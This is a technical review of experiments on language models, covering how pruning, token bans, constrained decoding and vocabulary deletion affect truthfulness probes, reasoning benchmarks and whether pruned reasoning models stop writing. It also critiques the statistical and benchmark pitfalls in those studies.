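A model's activations can show whether a statement it reads is true, even when its output doesn't. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements on six topics, such as "The moon orbits around the Earth", along with negated versions. They recorded the layer 12 activation vector at the last token of each statement and trained simple classifiers on these vectors to tell true from false. Pruning the model to 50% sparsity with Wanda made the classifiers less accurate on every set of statements.

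They also measured how far apart true and false statements lie, by dividing the variance between the two groups by the variance within them. Suppose one coordinate averages 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, with a variance of 4 within each group. The variance between the groups is 1, so the ratio is 0.25. If pruning doubles the variance within each group, the ratio falls to 0.125, even though the averages stay the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio fell moderately as sparsity rose to 50%, and sharply at 65%.

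Keeping more weights in the layers with the highest ratios reduced the classifiers' accuracy more than uniform pruning did. Fu and colleagues raised accuracy to 88% by also protecting early layers with many unusually high importance scores. Lower classifier accuracy means that truth is harder to read from one layer with a simple formula. It doesn't by itself show that the pruned model writes more falsehoods.

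Pruning can also raise a model's score on tests of which answers it prefers, without making it more truthful. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and its MC2 score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true options. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra narrowed the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.2 1B by 60%, and its MC2 score rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. The MC1 score, which counts only whether the single correct answer ranks first, stayed at about 24%.

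Martra attributes the rise mainly to scoring, which can make a model look more truthful because it can no longer tell the options apart. If a question has two true and two false options and the model gives the false ones 70% of the probability, it scores 30%. If pruning leaves it with no preference, it gives each option 25% and scores 50%.

Pruning seems to make models invent less when they summarize a document. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), using automatic measures of whether the document supports the summary. When Llama 2 13B was pruned with Wanda, one measure of its risk of inventing content fell to 98% of the original model's at 10% sparsity, 90% at 30% and 73% at 50%. When OPT-IML 30B was pruned with SparseGPT, its risk fell to 90% at 50% sparsity.

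They suggest that pruned models rely more on the document, since the models' summaries shared more words with it. That would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that pruning damages recall before it damages reading. But it can't be the whole explanation for the Llama 2 models, whose summaries shared fewer words with the document as sparsity rose to 30%, while the measured risk was already declining. The result also applies only when the model has a document to draw on, which it didn't in the MKQA test.

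Social bias scores can mislead in the same way as MC2. Some bias tests offer two versions of a sentence, one with a stereotype and one without, and the ideal result is to prefer each version half the time. A model so damaged that it chooses at random would get a perfect score. A fall in measured bias after pruning is therefore convincing only if the model can still tell sensible sentences from nonsense. Pruning can also change how readily a chat model refuses harmful requests, so developers need to retest refusals.

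### Instruction following from two starting points

The claim that pruning can reduce factual knowledge while improving instruction following also comes from Martra's study. The method scores each neuron by the difference between its highest and lowest incoming weights, then removes the neurons with the lowest scores. Removing 10% of the neurons this way from Llama 3.2 3B cut its MMLU score from 56.1% to 43.3% and its GSM8K score from 26.8% to 14.2%, while its IFEval score rose from 9.4% to 13.1%.

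These were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Martra also pruned the instruction-tuned version of the 1B model and got a very different result.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Neurons removed | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 31.1 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Base | 40% | 26.9 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Base | 60% | 25.5 | 2.1 | 13.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0% | 45.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
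| Instruction-tuned | 40% | 26.1 | 1.7 | 14.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 60% | 24.6 | 1.9 | 13.7 |

The tuned model lost about 60% of its IFEval score. Martra's interpretation is that pruning selectively removed what instruction tuning had added and left the model's basic ability to follow instructions intact. A simpler explanation is that both models ended up scoring about as low as a model without the tested abilities would. Their MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they solve almost no GSM8K problems. IFEval checks requirements such as avoiding commas, which a text may satisfy by accident, so a score of about 14% may reflect little ability to follow instructions.

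The improvement in the base models is probably not random, since all twelve pruned versions scored higher than their originals. But even the best of them scored only 18.1%, and an ability that a model hardly has can't degrade much. This partly resolves the conflict with the study that found that instruction following degrades fastest.

### Chance and causes

A stable score can also be misleading. In the same study, Llama 3.2 1B scored 63.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 62.2% after losing 40% of its neurons. About 62% of the correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", so the model may have answered "yes" almost every time before and after pruning. If so, the scores don't measure what it lost.

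Martra compared 12 pruned models with their originals on 13 tests, which makes 156 comparisons. If pruning had no effect, about eight of those comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance.

Counting flips helps show whether a small difference in accuracy is real. Suppose two pruned models each answer 10 fewer questions correctly than the original on a 1,000-question test, a drop of one percentage point. The first turned 55 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, for a total of 100 flips. If those flips went in random directions, the net change would typically be about √100 = 10, so this drop could easily be chance. The second turned 11 right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. With only 12 random flips, the net change would typically be about 3.5, so this drop is probably real.

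As another safeguard, Felicio registered five predictions before collecting data on how compressed models behave on computer code. Two held for all eight models, including the prediction that flips would closely match total variation. The other three, about the Kullback–Leibler divergence, were based on patterns in the earlier data, but each failed for at least half of the models.

Even a reliable difference in scores doesn't show which deletions caused it. Pruning a model with eight billion weights to 50% sparsity removes several billion at once, and any of them could have lowered a score in German. Researchers could narrow this down by restoring the deleted weights one group at a time and repeating the test. The results could still mislead them if two groups did the same job, because restoring either one would bring the score back.

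## Experiments that ban tokens during generation

A token ban doesn't change the weights, so a lower score under a ban means that the model does worse when it has to write something else, not that the weights have lost an ability. Such a result shows that the model relied on a particular way of reaching its answer, but it doesn't show where in the network the ability lies.

Most of these experiments ban words such as "wait" and "hmm". Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, often use these words when they start to check or rethink a step. Three studies from June 2025 banned such words and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the models need them.

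### The arithmetic of a ban

At each step, the program sets the logits of the banned tokens to minus infinity, or to a large negative number, before it applies softmax. Let P(B) be the total probability that the model gave to the banned tokens. Softmax shares this probability among the allowed tokens in proportion to what they already had:

qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − P(B)) for allowed tokens, and qᵢ = 0 for banned ones

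Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6, "So" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. If the program bans "Wait", the probability of "So" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the combined probability of the others rises to 0.25. "So" is still three times as likely as the others combined.

Every allowed token's probability grows by the same factor, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is simple:

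Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −ln(1 − P(B))

In the example, the divergence is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. (In the other direction, it is infinite, because the original model gives some probability to a token that the new distribution rules out.) If "Wait" had a probability of only 0.001, the divergence would be 0.001 nats. Banning one word therefore barely changes the distribution at most positions, but changes it a great deal at the few where the model was likely to write that word.

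Some programs subtract a fixed penalty from the logit instead of blocking the token. A penalty of 3 would reduce "Wait" from 60% to about 7% in this example, so the model would still write it now and then.

Banning a token can also make unlikely tokens available for sampling. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them to reach a total probability of, say, 0.95. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.90, "So" 0.06 and four other tokens 0.01 each, the program normally samples only from "Wait" and "So". If it bans "Wait" before applying this rule, the probability of "So" rises to 0.6 and that of each of the other four to 0.1, so the program can sample any of the five.

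A ban also acts only at the step where the banned word would appear, so it can force the model into text that it would otherwise almost never write. Suppose a model starts half its solutions with method A and half with method B. After A, it writes a banned word 98% of the time, and after B it never does. Of the original model's solutions that avoid the word, only about 2% use method A. Under the ban, half of all solutions use method A, and the model has to continue each one in a way it rarely would otherwise. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024), a paper on forcing a model's output to follow a grammar, describes this distortion. A ban can therefore do harm even if the banned word itself was useless.

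### What a list of banned words covers

A tokenizer usually has several tokens for one word, such as "wait", "Wait", "WAIT" and the versions with a space in front, so banning one leaves the others available. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by banning every token that contains a listed word. They took the list from the most frequent words in 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The paper gives the number of words as 15 but prints 17, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check", "maybe", "now" and "any".

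This method also matches unrelated words. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Ohio", which contains "oh", and they removed unreasonable matches by hand. Similarly, "know" contains "now", "many" contains "any", and "distribution" contains "but". Banning those longer words would interfere with ordinary mathematical writing, so the results depend on how carefully someone edits the list.

Long words and phrases are harder to ban because they can span several tokens. A tokenizer may cut "Alternatively" into three, and banning the first would also block other words that start with it. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, instead blocked only the last token of a banned word, and only when the earlier ones had just appeared. This is more precise, but the model has already written most of the word and has to turn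 it into something else.

Even when every spelling of a word is banned, a model can say the same thing in other ways. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, noticed that a model might write "But wait" when they banned "Wait". In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model that couldn't use any of the listed words wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem.

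### Conflicting results on reflection words

Wang and colleagues tested their ban, NoWait, on problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. The models could generate up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
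| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The answers got much shorter, while accuracy hardly changed. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B went from 110 correct answers to 107 out of 150 (30 problems, each run five times). The ban did more harm to models that reason about images. On EMMA-mini, a test of such reasoning, it shortened Kimi-VL's answers by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%.

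Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, also concluded that models don't need these words. They blocked eight words and phrases in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". They report that the ban made answers 30.6% shorter and changed the average score on six mathematics tests from 43.9 to 44.0. However, the six scores in their table average 41.5 without the ban and 40.9 with it, so accuracy probably fell slightly.

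Qian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They chose which words to ban using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each token the model wrote, they estimated the mutual information between the last layer's vector and the vector for the correct answer. At most 5% of tokens were peaks, with values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. These peaks often occurred at words like "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Banning those words significantly reduced accuracy on mathematics tests, while banning the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect.

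The model computes the vector at each peak before the program picks the token. Banning "Wait" therefore leaves that vector unchanged, and the model can still use what it computed there when it generates later tokens. The loss must come from the different text that the model goes on to read, not from removing the information at the peaks.

### Answers that reach the length limit

A ban that shortens answers can raise a score simply because more answers finish within the token limit. Ding and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens. Without the ban, their model's answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410 tokens, so many must have reached the limit before giving a result. With the ban, the average was 5,694.

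They report that failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37% with the ban. These seem to be shares of the wrong answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems on which accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. If so, such failures fell from about 18 to 8 per 100 problems, while all other errors rose from about 3 to 14. Perhaps the model couldn't have solved the extra problems it finished, or perhaps the ban caused new mistakes that cancelled out the benefit of finishing more answers.

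Yu and colleagues set an even lower limit of 4,096 tokens. Without a ban, their larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 21.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a limit of 32,768. Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-weight model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the roughly 10% that guessing among ten options would earn, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Under such a limit, almost anything that shortens the model's reasoning may help.

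Small models did lose accuracy when they had more room to write. Wang and colleagues also tried NoWait on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while that of the 32-billion-weight model changed little. The smaller models had learned to reason by distillation from larger ones, and the largest by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to distillation, which they think makes a model depend on the form of the solutions it copied. But the distilled models were also all smaller, so size could equally be the cause.

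### Choosing words for comparison

To test whether reflection words are special, Yu and colleagues also banned other words for comparison. Their main list has 31 different words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "let", "I" and "we". One comparison list has words that the model uses about as often, such as "that", "this" and "which", and another has ordinary words chosen at random, such as "first", "value" and "result". They also tried a prompt that asked the model to avoid the reflection words without blocking them.

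| Model and test | No ban | Reflection words | Similar frequency | Random words | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BigBench-Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| 1.5B, BigBench-Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 33.1 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
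| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 78.2 |

GSM8K is the most useful of these tests because its problems are easy enough that the length limit should matter least. Banning reflection words lowered the larger model's score by 1.7 points and the smaller one's by 3.0, and banning other common words lowered both slightly more. The smaller model's score on AIME 2024 also fell by about the same amount whether Yu and colleagues banned reflection words or words of similar frequency. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from losing common words in general.

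This casts doubt on the comparison in Qian and colleagues' study. These models have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens, most of which almost never appear in mathematics solutions. If the study drew its random tokens from the whole vocabulary, the banned probability P(B) was close to zero at nearly every step, and the ban could have had almost no effect. A fair comparison would match the banned probability as well as the number of tokens.

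The effect also depends on which words are banned. Words like "So", "Therefore" and "Let" introduce ordinary steps of a solution, while the other two studies from June 2025 mostly banned words that interrupt a step or question it. A small test in *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that losing the ordinary connecting words does less harm. Banning "I", "Therefore", "The", "Let" and "First" in a 32-billion-weight distilled DeepSeek model lowered its average score on three tests only from 81.0% to 80.2%, while banning "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If" lowered it to 77.3%. One of the three tests was AIME 2024, where a single problem changes the average by about 1.1 points.

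Differences in models and length limits probably explain more of the conflict than differences in word lists do. In Wang and colleagues' tests, large models with enough tokens to finish lost little, while small distilled models lost a lot on hard problems. Five of the six reasoning models in Qian and colleagues' study were distilled, so large losses there would not be surprising. Ding's and Yu's teams also used small distilled models, but with short length limits that favor shorter answers. Confirming this explanation would require banning the same words in the same models at several length limits.

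### More attempts at each problem

Yu and colleagues also let the models try each question several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With 16 attempts, the ban raised the larger model's score on MMLU-Pro from 70.1% to 72.0%. They take such gains as evidence that the model can still find correct lines of reasoning without the banned words.

On a multiple-choice test, however, guessing is also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. A program that picks at random among ten options would be right at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time, which is higher than the model's score with or without the ban. A ban could therefore raise this score by making the answers more random. The result on AIME 2024 is more convincing because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. The AIME score with 16 attempts rose from 48.1% to 58.8%, though some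 of the gain may come from more answers finishing in time.

### Reflection without the usual words

Yu and colleagues compared blocking the words with asking the model to avoid them, using another language model to judge whether each answer checked or reconsidered its own working. When they blocked the words in the 7-billion-weight model on GSM8K, nearly all the answers that had contained reflection still did. When they only asked the model to avoid the words, many answers no longer contained reflection. On MMLU-Pro, however, the prompt didn't reliably remove the words, and some, including "wait", became more frequent.

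On GSM8K, the prompt that reduced reflection lowered accuracy more than the ban did, by 3.5 points compared with 1.7. This fits the idea that checking helps and the specific words don't matter much, but the prompt also asked for formal, objective language, which could have changed the solutions in other ways. The prompt's scores on AIME 2024 are weak evidence because each equals a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests that they come from one run and not from the average of five that the paper describes.

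Words like "wait" are more common in wrong solutions. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability of "Wait" at the start of each paragraph in the distilled 32-billion-weight model. It averaged 25.8% in solutions with wrong answers and 15.4% in solutions with right answers. Ding and colleagues found that wrong answers contained twice as many of the eight words and phrases they studied as right answers.

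These correlations don't show that the words cause errors, because hard problems lead to both more rethinking and more wrong answers. When Hwang and colleagues banned the words that were more common in wrong solutions, accuracy fell in two of three models. They present their main findings as correlations and say that testing the role of individual uses of "wait" would require direct interventions.

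They also tracked the probability that the model would answer correctly if stopped partway through its working. In successful solutions, this probability often jumped at one point, and the model wrote "wait" both before and after the jump. A check after the jump might catch an error, but often it only goes over a result the model has already found. Blocking these later checks could save text with little loss of accuracy, which may partly explain why bans shorten answers so much.

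Ding and colleagues inserted "wait" once into each of 100 answers that didn't contain it, which raised the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 positions about a hundredfold. In the answers that used the word most, its average probability was 0.88 at the positions where the model wrote it. Banning "wait" at such positions multiplies the probability of every other token by about eight.

A model's activations also influence its reasoning before it writes "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied a distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion weights. They trained a second network to break the model's activations down into 32,768 features, each corresponding to a direction in the residual stream. They picked the 50 features that most raised the probability that the next token would be "wait" and the 50 that most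 lowered it.

Adding one of these directions to the stream while the model was writing often changed how it reasoned next. Depending on the feature, the model went back to an earlier approach, expressed uncertainty or wrapped up its answer. This suggests that "wait" partly reflects a state the model is already in, and that banning the word leaves that state in place. However, the strongest additions were 1.5 times as long as the model's own activation, which is a large disturbance, and the researchers examined these changes in reasoning on only one prompt. When they added each of four features during the first 100 tokens of solutions to 100 mathematics problems, accuracy stayed near its original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

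### Banning a language

A ban can cover a whole language. Some reasoning models switch between English and Chinese while working on a problem, even when the question is in only one of them. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues forced the model to use one language by blocking the tokens of the other, which reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points.

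The model still had the same knowledge and could express all of its working in the permitted language, so the result suggests that it sometimes does better when it can switch languages. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm, and accuracy improved when they used it to guide the model's choices. A complete ban therefore removes helpful switches as well as harmful ones.

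It is unclear how much of the 5.6 points comes from losing Chinese or English itself. When the model switches languages, most of the probability may be on tokens of the other language, and the ban then forces it to choose among unlikely tokens. Banning an equally probable set of tokens within the same language would show how much harm this disruption alone does.

A language ban can also block characters that don't belong to the language. Some tokenizers store rare characters as sequences of bytes, and the bytes of a rare Chinese character can also appear in a mathematical symbol. A program that blocks those bytes everywhere may also prevent the model from writing the symbol.

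### Banning free-form answers

Software often needs a model's output in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. To guarantee the format, the program can block every token that would break it. The set of banned tokens changes at each step, and sometimes only one token is allowed.

Tam, Wu and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that such restrictions harm reasoning. They compared free-form answers with several kinds of restricted output and found that stricter formats generally reduced performance more on reasoning tasks, while performance on classification tasks held steady or improved. But in one of the reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in its JSON, so it answered before writing any reasoning. This part of the result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of JSON itself.

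Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, a blog post for .txt, a company that makes software for restricting model output. He pointed out that the original study had used different prompts for free and restricted answers. When he matched the prompts more closely and used a format that left room for reasoning, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with the restriction than without it on all three tasks he tried. The company had an interest in this result, and the differences were small, but the criticism of the prompts is fair.

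Later work supports a narrower version of the original claim. In *CRANE* (2025), Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a model loses reasoning ability if the format permits only the final answer. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and writing out intermediate steps lets it continue the computation over many tokens. Their method lets the model reason freely and enforces the format only for the parts of the output that need it. It improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic reasoning.

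Wang and colleagues' experiments show that accuracy depends much more on the models' reasoning than on the reflection words in it. For comparison, they used a prompt to make the models skip their reasoning and allowed them up to 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 81.3% to 25.3%, and its average answer shrank from 12,720 tokens to 2,511. When they banned the reflection words instead, it scored 83.3% and averaged 10,732 tokens.

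### Deleting rare tokens from the vocabulary

Deleting a token from the model makes its ban permanent. A model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and these vectors make up a large part of a small model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they hold about 136 million of the 494 million weights. In *COMPACT*, Kwek and Yin (2025) deleted the vectors of the rarest tokens and removed neurons from the feed-forward blocks.

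Unlike an ordinary ban, deleting tokens from the vocabulary changes how the model reads text as well as how it writes it. The tokenizer can no longer use the deleted tokens, so it splits rare words into smaller pieces. The model can still read and write these words, but it has lost the vectors it learned for them as whole words and has to recognize them from their pieces.

Kwek and Yin tried different combinations of the two deletions on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and each combination removed about 37% of the weights. The unpruned model averages 50.2 on their seven tests, and guessing would average 28.6.

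| Tokens kept | Neurons kept per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 151,936 (all) | 2,048 | 31.6 |
| 111,104 | 2,560 | 33.1 |
| 49,536 | 3,456 | 35.3 |
| 9,088 | 3,968 | 32.4 |

The best version had lost two thirds of its vocabulary. It kept 31% of the original model's margin above random guessing, compared with 14% for the version that lost only neurons. When the method removed 20% of the weights, the model scored 26.3% on GSM8K, down from 34.9%. With each of four other pruning methods that removed about as much, it scored 0.5% or less.

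These results show that rare tokens aren't needed for the seven tests, all of which are in English. Kwek and Yin deleted tokens from the end of the vocabulary list, where the rarest ones usually are. But Qwen's developers built their vocabulary by adding Chinese and other non-English tokens to an existing one, and many of these come late in the list. A large share of the deleted tokens may therefore belong to languages that the tests don't cover.

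The choice of neurons adds to this risk. When Kwek and Yin measured how active each neuron was, they ignored the tokens they were about to delete, because those tokens would never appear again. A neuron that responds only to such tokens scores zero, so the method deletes it. But the words will still appear, split into pieces, and the calibration text was not split that way. The scores therefore can't show whether the neuron would have helped the model recognize those words.

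Perplexity can't fairly compare a model before and after tokens are deleted, because the deletion itself lowers perplexity. If the deleted tokens used to receive 5% of the probability at each position, deleting them raises the probability of every remaining token by about 5%. Perplexity on a text without those tokens then falls by 5%, although the model has learned nothing. Splitting words into more tokens also lowers perplexity, because it lowers the average loss per token. A text with a total loss of 60 nats over 20 tokens has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 24 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the perplexity is e^2.5, or about 12. For these reasons, Kwek and Yin compare their models by task scores instead of perplexity.

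## Experiments that try to recover what was lost

A pruned model may score low on a task even though the ability is still in the network. Researchers can test for this by trying to restore the ability and measuring how much help that takes. If a small change that adds little information is enough, much of the ability was probably still there. If only long training works, the model may have relearned it.

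### Why recovery is hard to interpret

Suppose a pruned model solves 400 of 1,000 arithmetic problems, but solves 700 after someone adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at every token. The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the 300 extra answers, and the remaining weights must compute them.

A fixed vector can raise a score without restoring anything the model lost. If 62% of the answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", a vector that makes a randomly guessing model always answer "yes" raises its score from 50% to 62%. A vector may also push a model towards the answer format a test expects, which the original model may not have followed either.

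Recovery after long training is just as ambiguous, because the training may have been a slow way to find a small correction. Failure to recover a lost ability shows only that this kind of training didn't restore it.

Three checks help explain why a pruned model improves after retraining. Training the original model the same way shows how much of the gain is unrelated to pruning. Training a model that never had the ability shows how fast a model can learn it from scratch. If training on one subject also improves another, the model probably didn't learn the second subject from the training data.

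### Reasoning models that do not stop

A reasoning model can find the right answer and still fail if it keeps writing until it runs out of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues studied this failure in six reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They pruned the models, mostly with SparseGPT, and limited each answer to 16,384 tokens. The table shows what happened to the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct answers on harder MATH-500 problems and on LiveCodeBench programming problems.

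| Test and sparsity | Still right | Never finished | Finished but wrong | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500, 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500, 70% | 25.6% | 67.5% | 7.0% | 78.6% |
| Code, 50% | 64.9% | 11.4% | 23.7% | 73.2% |
| Code, 60% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 26.8% | 48.1% |

On MATH-500, raising sparsity from 50% to 60% more than quadrupled the share of unfinished answers, while wrong answers hardly increased. The wrong answers may have little to do with pruning, because the model finished with a wrong answer about as often (5%) when only 10% of its weights were removed and its overall score almost matched the original's. The program samples tokens at random, so a second run of the original would also miss some problems that it solved the first time.

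On code, however, the pruned model had serious problems besides failing to stop. About 10% of the programs it finished were wrong at 10% sparsity, and more than half were wrong at 60%.

### Right answers in unfinished working

At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished MATH-500 answers already contained the right result, typically after about 2,100 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found these cases by searching for phrases such as "thus the answer" followed by the right value. This method matched a separate language model's classifications on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

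A model can write the right answer and later change it. If the right answer is 12, the model might write "so the answer is 12" after 2,100 tokens and "so the answer is 15" after 5,000. Stopping it would help only between those two points.

The researchers also calculated what the score would be if unfinished answers that stated the right result counted as correct. At 60% sparsity, it would rise from 70.2% to 75.2%. The unpruned model scored 85.1%, so this accounts for about a third of the loss. The true share may be higher, because about 22% of the answers never finished, and if 41.4% of those contained the right result, the score would rise by about 9 points, not 5. One description of the calculation mentions only explicitly stated answers, and that stricter rule may explain the smaller figure.

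### Harder questions and longer limits

The high accuracy among finished answers could be misleading, because the pruned model may be finishing mostly the easier problems. Suppose the original model solved 70 easy and 30 hard problems. The pruned model finishes 68 of the easy ones and gets 66 right, but finishes only 10 of the hard ones and gets 6 right. Its accuracy is 92% across all finished answers but only 60% on the hard problems. Since 20 of the 22 unfinished answers are on hard problems, making the model finish them would recover fewer than 92% of them.

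A test with a longer limit shows that this problem is real. Nguyen and colleagues let the unfinished answers to AIME 2025 problems continue to 65,536 tokens. At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 7B model's 51 unfinished answers finished, but at most two were right, so accuracy among finished answers fell from 52.2% to 35.2%. At 60% sparsity, 10 of 68 finished and none were right. At 70%, none of the 97 finished.

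The researchers conclude that the original limit wasn't the main cause of the failures. But the result weakens their argument that the model failed because it couldn't stop, not because it couldn't reason. At 50% sparsity, the model eventually stopped on most of these competition problems, but its answers were nearly always wrong. Similarly, the original model finished 20 of the 24 answers it had left unfinished and got none right.

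A test of a token ban supports the same conclusion. The researchers blocked any token that would complete a 32-token sequence the model had already written. In the 14-billion-weight model at 60% sparsity, this raised the share of AIME answers that finished from 39.2% to 70.0%, but accuracy went from 26.7% to 25.0%.

The best evidence that pruned models fail to stop comes from an experiment that gave them the answer. The researchers cut off the original 7B model's correct MATH-500 solutions shortly after they reached the answer, then had the pruned model continue from there, 32 times for each of 80 problems. It failed to finish 2% of the time at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60% and 65% at 70%. These rates are close to the 3.8%, 16.8% and 67.5% in the table, although the sets of problems differ. Giving the model the answer apparently did little to help it stop, so the difficulty of the problems can't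 be the whole explanation.

When given the answer, the 14B model failed 8% of the time at 60% sparsity and 54% at 70%, compared with 16% and 75% when it had to solve the problems itself. Difficulty probably explains more of the failures for this model.

### Replaying the original's working

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether pruning had destroyed the signal to stop reasoning. They fed the original model's complete, correct solutions through the pruned models and measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped.

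| Model and test | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek 14B, MATH-500 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.130 |
| OpenThinker3 7B, MATH-500 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.578 |

The signal is almost intact up to 60% sparsity. At 70%, it largely collapses in the DeepSeek models. Even then, the marker is billions of times more probable at the right place than at earlier points in the text, and it usually ranks among the ten most probable tokens there.

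However, a model that gives the marker a high probability in this test won't necessarily stop in practice. At 70% sparsity, OpenThinker3 7B still gave the marker a probability of 0.578, yet it failed to finish 99% of the MATH-500 answers that the unpruned model had got right. The replayed text comes from an intact model and leads up to a clear ending, so a pruned model may give the marker a high probability there even if it can't produce such an ending itself.

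The researchers suggest that pruned models get stuck repeating themselves instead. At points where the original model wrote a word like "wait", they compared the probability of repeating the previous paragraph with the probability of writing the original's next paragraph, over 32 tokens. In the 7B model, the typical odds of repetition rose from about 1 in 4 million before pruning to 1 in 15,000 at 60% sparsity and 1 in 150 at 70%.

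General damage could produce the same shift without any specific tendency to loop. The log odds changed by 10.3 nats between the original and the 70% model, or about 0.3 nats per token. Pruning would cause this change if it made the original's next paragraph that much harder to predict and left copying as easy as before.

The models' own writing is more direct evidence. When the 7B model pruned to 60% sparsity continued AIME solutions, a repeat followed 33% of repeated paragraphs and 6.4% of new ones, compared with 3% and 2.6% for the original model. At the pruned model's rates, only about 9% of all paragraphs would be repeats. This figure includes answers that finished, but it suggests that near-verbatim repetition is only part of what keeps the model writing.

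### Steering towards an ending

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make the pruned models stop by adding a vector to the residual stream. They collected many continuations of the same partial solution and separated those that finished from those that didn't. For each partial solution b, they averaged the activations in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and averaged the differences:

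r = average over b of (mean of finished − mean of unfinished)

Suppose the averages for one problem are (3, 1) for finished continuations and (1, 1) for unfinished ones, and for another problem they are (5, 4) and (3, 4). Subtracting the unfinished average from the finished one gives (2, 0) for both problems. The second coordinate depends on the problem and cancels out, which leaves a direction associated with finishing.

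During generation, the program adds this direction to one layer at every token:

h ← h + α · n · r/‖r‖

Here n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The added vector contains little information, but for the 7B model at 60% sparsity, α was 1.25, which made the vector longer than a typical activation.

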